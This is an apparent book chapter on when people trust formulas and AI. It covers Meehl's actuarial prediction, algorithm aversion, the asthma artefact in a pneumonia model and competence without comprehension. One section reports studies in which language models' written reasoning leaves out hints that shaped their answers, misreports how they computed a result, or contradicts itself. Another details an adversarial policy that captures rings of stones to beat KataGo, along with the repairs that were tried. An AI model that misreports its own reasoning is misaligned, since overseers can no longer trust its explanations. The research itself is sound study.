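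The other advantage of a formula is consistency. A judge who reads the same file on Monday and on Friday may give it two different scores because she is tired, or because the file before it was unusually good. Suppose her forecasts consist of a sound policy plus random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

accuracy of her forecasts = accuracy of her policy × √(share of variation due to the policy)

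If a judge's policy alone would reach a correlation of 0.50, and 64 per cent of the variation in her forecasts comes from the policy, she will reach only 0.40. In Dawes's data, crude copies of the Illinois judges did better on average than the judges themselves. When researchers worked out the weights that best described each judge's own forecasts and applied them mechanically, the average correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50.

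The formula doesn't need to understand anything about students for any of this. People supplied the relevant facts, and using a formula kept them from weighing those facts differently from one day to the next. A person who defers to such a formula relies on its regularity, as Kant's neighbours relied on the regularity of his walk.

### The broken leg

Some psychologists thought it was a mistake to apply group frequencies to individuals. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He might be certain to reoffend or certain not to, for reasons peculiar to him. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play just once would still prefer a revolver holding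 one bullet to a revolver holding five. In a 2005 article on Meehl's work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove maintained that nobody had significantly improved on Meehl's defence of applying group frequencies to individuals.

The roulette player, however, knows only the number of bullets in each revolver. Meehl accepted that an expert sometimes knows more than that, and he gave the best-known example. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg and is in plaster. No sensible person would stick to 90 per cent. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are so rare that the sample behind it contained few or none.

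This case shows most clearly what understanding adds to a good record. Someone who hears about the broken leg doesn't need statistics on how often people in casts go to the cinema. She knows what a cast does to a leg and what a trip to the cinema involves, so she can see that the fact matters and roughly how much. A statistician could later add a term for broken legs to the formula, but the next obstacle might be a snowstorm or a sick child. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, and the same difficulty made step 2 of the argument for trust plausible.

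The limitation applies to formulas with a fixed set of inputs, not to all machines. A language model accepts ordinary text, so a user can tell it about the leg, but only testing can show whether its answer then changes as it should.

One justified override does not show that overrides usually help. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of them. If she picks the ten no better than chance, she will spoil about eight correct predictions and fix two, leaving about 74 correct. Her reversals help only if the formula is wrong in more than half the cases she picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that a candidate is unusually determined probably doesn't.

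Early evidence suggested that experts see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study from Meehl's review in which 14 counsellors, all graduate students, predicted college grades. Eleven were less accurate than a statistical equation, and the other three were not significantly better. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction first tended to do worse than if they had simply repeated it, though this result was on the border of statistical significance. Seeing the prediction still helped the weaker counsellors, who then did as well as the good ones.

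Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If these managers had been acting on good private information about the applicants, their exceptions should have increased the average time workers stayed.

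Human judgement looks better in sales forecasting. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where staff could change the computer's figure. In three of the four, their changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often did harm, and staff were too ready to raise a forecast. This fits Meehl's broken-leg example. A planner who knows that a big promotion starts on Monday has the same kind of information and makes a large correction, whereas many small corrections may have little reason behind them.

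*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, provides the broadest recent evidence, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. Stubbornness does not account for all of the losses, since people can also accept a machine's mistakes, as radiologists sometimes do. The result makes it hard to assume that a person who makes the final decision will correct more of a machine's errors than she adds.

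### Avoiding formulas and preferring them

Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of evidence against it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey looked for a reason in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), a set of five experiments. In most of them, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Others watched a person forecast, watched both, or saw neither. All then chose whether their pay for a further round would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

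The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the business-school experiments, and the gap was much larger in a task about airline traffic. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In the first experiment, about a quarter of those who had seen it bet on it, compared with well over half of those who had not. This was true even of people who had watched the model beat a human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

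Participants' opinions about the two kinds of forecaster may explain this. They tended to think that the model was better at weighing facts consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptional candidates. They also seem to have thought that a person might correct an error next time, while a model would keep making it. That is a reasonable belief about a fixed formula, but it doesn't follow that the person will improve enough to outperform it.

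Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and then gave a final estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. They measured its influence as

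weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised that the answer is 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from people. Participants showed the same preference when forecasting pop-chart positions and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

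The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and her colleagues gave people advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail, and many of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model when they had not seen it perform. Seeing it make errors put people off. In real use, nearly everyone eventually sees some errors, so a preference measured before then may not last.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, gives a more general explanation. Across 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, people tended to prefer AI to a human when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer the human. The wish for individual treatment resembles Allport's objection, and it persists in areas such as medical diagnosis, where Grove and his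 colleagues found that formulas usually do at least as well as experts.

These experiments measure reliance, which can occur with little or no trust, as Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) note in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, a review of 1,156 articles. Giving an algorithm's advice a high weight therefore does not show what attitude a person had towards the algorithm.

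### Intelligence, experience and advice from a language model

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) comes closer to that attitude. Earlier research had linked human-like features to trust. For example, people trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name and a voice, even though neither made it a better driver. But such features can make a machine seem cleverer, more capable of feeling, or both. Colombatto and colleagues wanted to know which of these impressions goes with taking a machine's advice.

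The researchers recruited 500 American adults online in the summer of 2024, matching the census by age and gender. They excluded 90, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 410. They had originally planned for 200. When the first results were inconclusive, they registered a larger sample in advance and added Bayesian analyses, because ordinary significance tests are less dependable when researchers extend a study after looking at the data.

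Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Before or after the quiz, participants rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt.

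Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About 43 per cent were sure it had no consciousness. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched 58 per cent of the time.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 0.31 percentage points for each additional point of rated intelligence (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). Those who rated it higher on experience switched less often, with a coefficient of −1.04 (interval −2.04 to −0.04). This second coefficient is larger in size but much less certain. Because the analysis let the effect of each rating depend on the other, neither coefficient is a simple slope for the typical participant. Colombatto and colleagues describe the negative relationship as weak.

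Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not take its advice more either. The correlation was −0.10, too small to establish a negative link, but the data were about fifty times more likely under no correlation than under a positive one. Yet when the researchers asked at the end how much participants trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, those who thought it more conscious reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.25. Anyone who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that believing a machine is conscious makes people depend on it more.

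On this task, people who thought the language model capable of feeling did not listen to it more than others did. This suggests that people's choices reflected a belief about its competence, the first of the beliefs in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, more than a belief in its good will. But good will matters little in a quiz about populations, where participants have no reason to wonder whether ChatGPT might want to mislead them about Colombia. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that ratings of experience might matter more when people ask for advice on relationships or mental health. Their study is also correlational, so it cannot show that thinking of the program as intelligent caused anyone to switch.

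It also does not show whether participants were right to switch. Their first answers were correct 62.7 per cent of the time and the advice was correct 62.5 per cent of the time, so switching barely changed their accuracy, which ended at 63.1 per cent. People who happened to receive better advice were no more willing to take it. They had little opportunity to tell the difference, since the quiz checked only whether they remembered the advice. For calibrated reliance, which matches the delegate's reliability, they would have needed a record of the advice's accuracy, like the one Dietvorst's participants saw and then discounted. ChatGPT would probably have scored well above 62 per cent on country populations. Participants who thought highly of it may therefore have been right about ChatGPT but given too much weight to answers that came from other people.

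## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Someone who has no record of a program's accuracy, or who doubts that the record covers her case, may ask for an explanation instead. People who favour doing so usually cite a 1990s medical study in which researchers rejected their most accurate program because they could not tell what it had learned.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an effort to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate programs were neural networks, machine-learning models that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns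 a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

A less accurate program in the study produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the ones the researchers asked thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma tend to notice trouble with their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treated them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

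The researchers had fitted the neural network to the same patients, so they assumed it had picked up the same pattern. They knew how to correct it for asthma, for instance by refitting it without the asthma patients. They worried more that it might contain other patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. Its weight on asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but they could see that weight and change it by hand.

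### The target and the task

Some invented numbers show how a rule can fit the records and still be deadly. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients with pneumonia:

| Invented example | Patients | Care they received | Deaths in the records | Deaths if all had gone home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| No asthma | 900 | Ordinary ward | 99 (11%) | 135 (15%) |

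The rule that asthma lowers the risk is correct about these records. It would also pass a test on next year's patients, as long as doctors kept sending people with asthma to intensive care. But if the hospital used the rule to pick 100 low-risk patients to send home, it would pick those with asthma, and 30 of them would die instead of 5. Sending home 100 of the other patients at random would raise the expected deaths in that group only from 11 to 15.

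The model estimates the probability of death given the facts about a patient and the care that doctors chose at the time. A decision about admission depends on a different quantity:

benefit of admission = P(death if sent home) − P(death if admitted)

In the example, this is 25 percentage points for patients with asthma and 4 for the others. The hospital can't calculate the figure for patients with asthma from its records, or from more records of the same kind, because it never sent a patient with asthma home.

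A model's target is the quantity that programmers fit it to predict, and it can differ from the task that people want done. The studies comparing experts with formulas mostly avoided this problem, because both sides were predicting the same recorded outcome. The pneumonia network apparently predicted its target, deaths under existing care, quite well, but it did not predict who needed to be admitted, so a doctor who used it to make that decision could endanger patients. Caruana points out that an insurance company could properly use the asthma pattern to estimate how many customers will survive and need further care.

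He warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, because other facts in the records, such as wheezing, could carry some of the same information. The pattern would then be harder to find.

### How a readable model exposed the rule

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a model that is almost as easy to read as logistic regression. It gives each fact about a patient its own curve and adds up the values:

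score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and *f*ⱼ is the curve for the *j*-th fact, such as age. The last term covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent, close to the average in this dataset. A fact that adds one point to that score raises the risk to about 23 per cent.

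The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died, with 46 facts about each. On patients held back for testing, the model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. In this case, the researchers did not have to give up accuracy to get a model they could read.

The value for asthma was below zero, so anyone looking at the graph could see that the model treated asthma as protective. Doctors could remove the term or redraw it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. The graph for heart rate also looked odd, because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently,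 whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

The graph showed how asthma changed the model's risk estimate, but not why the pattern existed. The doctors explained it from their knowledge of hospitals. The data gave them no way to work out how far to raise the risk for asthma when they corrected it. A model can also be too large to show in full. A second model, for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important for each of three patients.

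The researchers could have found the asthma problem in the neural network without understanding how it worked, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. The network used 46 facts about each patient, so they could have tested every fact this way, although checking for combined effects would have meant testing 1,035 pairs alone. A program that accepts any text has no fixed list of facts to test. The readable model made the problem easier to find, but a person still had to recognise that the result was dangerous.

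### Trust based on reasoning and trust based on behaviour

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways people can come to trust a model for good reason. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

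Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reaches its answers and to find that this fits her view of how someone ought to reach them. A layperson who can follow every step of a simple medical model may still not know whether the steps are sensible. Extrinsic trust requires tests that resemble the cases in which she will depend on the model. The pneumonia network's tests did not meet this condition, because the test patients had all received the usual care, and the researchers planned to use the network's predictions to change that care.

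Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a model when she believes it can meet some "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, and accepts the risk that it won't. They borrow the idea from Hawley, but Hawley's trusted person has committed herself to doing something, while their model only has to be capable of doing what the contract requires. Their account is therefore closer to calibrated reliance than to trust in the full sense.

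They call trust warranted if it depends on how trustworthy the model is. To test this, they suggest measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making it worse, and checking whether trust falls. The people who took ChatGPT's supposed advice about populations did poorly on a similar test, because those given better advice were no more willing to follow it.

An explanation can increase trust without making it warranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which a visual interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics behind the models trusted them without good reason. If a well-designed interface can have this effect, a fluent written explanation might too, especially when the answer is wrong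 and the reader has no other way to check it.

### Intellectual debt

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Aspirin dates from 1897, but scientists could not explain how it worked until 1995. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) uses aspirin as an example of what he calls intellectual debt, which people take on when they use an answer that works before they know why. He says machine learning is spreading this practice from drug discovery to many other fields.

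Zittrain thinks the debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody understood it. But it is hard to predict when something will fail without knowing why it works. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, yet Google's image program labelled it guacamole. Debts can also combine. Two booksellers on Amazon once set their prices automatically, one at 99.83 per cent of its rival's price and the other at about 127 per cent. The prices rose by about 27 per cent in each round, until a used biology book cost more than $1.7 million. Both rules were simple, but understanding each program separately would not have prevented the result. Zittrain wants a public record of where people depend on unexplained answers, so that researchers can work first on those that matter most.

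Aspirin and the pneumonia network were both unexplained, but the evidence for them differed. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial tests the decision that doctors will face. The network's evidence came only from records of past care. A trial of its recommendations would have put patients at risk, but it might have exposed the asthma problem. This is one reason some writers put tested accuracy ahead of explanation.

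### Explanations that language models write

Popular arguments for explainable AI often contrast machines with people. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* describes a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. According to the essay, a human driver could explain her choice, which supports trust, but nobody could find an explanation among the car's trillions of parameters.

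Language models complicate this contrast because they readily produce explanations. Many write out steps before giving an answer, known as a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. They describe a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, researchers found a mixture of ordinary addition and something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

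The mistake in the explanation did no harm because the answer was right, but a similar mistake in medicine could. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent papers on medical AI relied on written reasoning as an account of how the model worked. A doctor who reads that a program recommended admission because of a patient's oxygen level may be checking a reason that had little to do with the recommendation.

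Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a claim that an expert prefers answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In one study that Barez and colleagues discuss, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged using hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on twelve models with public parameters and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The figures depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

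Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, sometimes explaining correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

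By a strict measure, such contradictions affected about 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards answering yes or no and then build an argument for that answer, though they note that a change of wording might instead lead the models to retrieve different facts. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

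Faithfulness also varies with the difficulty of the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by a small model, changed a step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. When they planted numerical errors in the solutions, the model went on to a wrong answer only 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems, but 64.5 per cent of the time on harder arithmetic. The written steps had little influence on the answers to easy problems, so reading them would reveal little about how the model reached those answers. The model depended more on the steps when the problems were hard, which makes a mistake in them a better warning of a mistake in the answer.

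In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the question changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered that a short piece of code would generate random numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts, down from 26 of 30.

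The readable pneumonia model passes this test easily, since its graphs show exactly how much the prediction changes if a patient has asthma. Language models are much harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions that people can read. None of them made predictions of how the model would respond to a changed question more accurate than reading the original conversation alone did.

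### Reasons that people make up

People are not always better at explaining themselves. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts that participants asked why they preferred one item to another gave plausible reasons that were not the real ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people chose between faces, then were shown a face they had not picked and asked to explain their choice. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing that face.

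Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the 1977 evidence compared what individuals said with effects measured across whole groups, so it could not show what any particular person knew about her own thinking. This is less of a problem with a language model, because researchers can give it the same question again without the hint. This makes its explanations easier to check than those of a person, who will remember the question after answering it once.

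Models may have some access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But in another study, models' statements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

If unfaithful explanations ruled out trust, they would rule out much of the trust between people. But on Hawley's account, a person's explanation can also amount to a commitment, even if she is partly wrong about what led to her decision. If a doctor says she is sending a patient home because his oxygen level is normal, he has reason to expect her to reconsider if it drops. He can hold her to that, and he may fairly feel let down if it drops and she refuses to see him. Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat used two different standards,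 and nobody had committed to either.

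## Go programs and competence without comprehension

A Go program plays moves without explaining them, so the question of whether its explanations are faithful does not arise. The result of the game shows how good the moves were, and the best programs have been stronger than any human player for nearly a decade. Go is therefore a useful case for asking how much we can infer about a machine's understanding from a nearly perfect record.

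In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group removes that group from the board. Beginners learn to count liberties in their first lessons.

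### How the programs choose a move

Go has too many possible positions for any computer to examine more than a tiny fraction of them. AlphaGo, made by the London company DeepMind, and KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, therefore combine a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo's network learned to do this from games the program played against itself, while the network in the 2016 version of AlphaGo first learned from records of human games.

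The search then checks the network's first impressions by looking ahead. On each pass, called a visit, it follows one line of play to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led to it. To decide which move to follow at each point, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here *Q* is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, *P* is the probability the network first gave it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 100. A favourite with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.40, tried 80 times, scores about 0.60. An unlikely move with *Q* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.05, tried three times, scores 0.625, so the search tries it next. If the positions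 that follow turn out well, the move's *Q* rises and the program may choose it.

The search can therefore override the network's initial estimate of a move. But it uses the same network to evaluate later positions, so an error that affects all of them can persist even after a long search.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players in the history of Go, and won four. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players had learned to avoid such a move so early because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, said it was not a human move, and then that it was beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply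 and lost the game.

According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, so the program did not find it by copying people. The move was also more than an oddity that happened to work once. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls his delight at a 2023 study which found that human players had improved by adopting the unconventional ideas of such programs. People could hardly have gained from those ideas if they worked only for a machine. Weinberger, as quoted in Clark (2017), *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, calls the way computers justify their conclusions "alien" but adds that this doesn't make it wrong.

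Human players have kept learning. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin started each game with a handicap of two stones already on the board, and he had studied the program for months. Some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary. Park Jung-sang, a professional commentator, credited the result to a decade of practice with AI.

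Lee's one win in 2016 gave an early hint of a different problem. In the fourth game, he placed his 78th move between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. That estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

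Specialists already knew that strong programs had gaps. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four leading professionals, often misplayed ladders, a pattern novices learn. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, on KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses. These gaps looked like rare problems that more training would fix.

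Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find such gaps in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early under a computer version of the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this with a simple restriction on passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

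The next attacker exploits a more serious weakness. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring, then closes in on the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few timely moves, but it plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

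KataGo lost 97 per cent of games to this attacker when playing with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs; it exploits one weakness in KataGo's play and has little other skill.

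Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the method against several other leading programs. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

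### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions that contained such rings as the starting point for a small share of its practice games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47 per cent of games, still by capturing a ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. One used nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a winning method and the defender then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which handles information from across the board differently. The attackers in the table had all trained to beat these defences, and they all won by capturing rings.

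| Program attacked | Repair | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More again, with new examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
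| Program with a vision transformer | Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs had some effect. After the nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker in nearly all games, and a new attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, another attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version. It used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally recapture.

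The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the program has continued to train since, so the weakness may be smaller now. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* proposes a network that mixes transformer layers with the older kind and claims progress on both rings and ladders. Neither that claim nor Shin's victory shows whether a newly trained attacker would still beat today's KataGo.

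### What the failure shows about KataGo's grasp

After the opening, almost every game of Go reaches positions that no one has played before, and KataGo handles nearly all of them better than a professional. It has certainly not just memorised its games, and by the usual standard it grasps the task. But it plays badly in one family of new positions.

Wu has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's liberties. In a network like KataGo's, each layer passes information from a point on the board to its neighbours, so the network may count liberties by adding up totals as they travel along the stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel back to where they started, and the network counts the same liberties again. It then evaluates a ring that is about to die as safe. Wu found that the misjudgement tends to disappear when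 he edits a position to break the ring. Large rings are also rare, probably appearing in fewer than one game in a thousand, so practice games did little to train the network to use a better method.

The vision transformer, a different kind of network, had the same weakness, which counts against part of this explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself. Whatever the cause, the program seems to have learned something that matches the number of liberties in ordinary positions but not in rings. A beginner who has learned the rule can apply it to a ring without having seen one before. Repaired versions of KataGo could handle the rings they had practised on but still fail on others that people find almost identical and no harder to defend.

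### Dennett on competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called ability of this kind "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that people wrongly assume that competence must come from comprehension. Termites build tall, ventilated mounds that resemble the towers of Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, but unlike Gaudí, they have no plan of what they are building. Natural selection shaped their behaviour, which works for good reasons that no termite has ever thought of. Dennett saw the same possibility in Alan Turing's work on computers. People who did sums for a living had to understand arithmetic, but Turing showed how a machine could do them in steps that required no understanding.

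On this view, there can be a good reason for move 37 even if nothing in AlphaGo represents that reason. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many competences, such as applying an idea in an unfamiliar setting, noticing a mistake and explaining the idea to someone else. KataGo can do the first very well within ordinary Go but has very little ability to do the other two.

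Dennett's older example of the digger wasp resembles the ring attack. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check the nest. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the nest again, reportedly up to forty times if the experimenter keeps moving it. The routine looks like careful planning until someone interferes with it. Later observers found that many wasps stop repeating the check much sooner, so the story exaggerates how rigid they are, but it illustrates how competence can look like comprehension in the conditions that shaped it.

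Dennett worried less that machines would take power than that people would overestimate how much their tools comprehend, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". Beliefs about comprehension matter because they affect how people extend a good record to new cases. Someone who sees KataGo beat professionals is likely to conclude that it understands capture. It then seems obvious that KataGo will notice when a ring of stones is in danger, so there seems to be no need to test it.

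He also wanted developers to advertise the known gaps in their systems, much as drug companies have to list side effects. That would help with ladders, which were a well-known gap, but it would not have helped with rings before 2022, because the developers did not know about them.

### Searle's room

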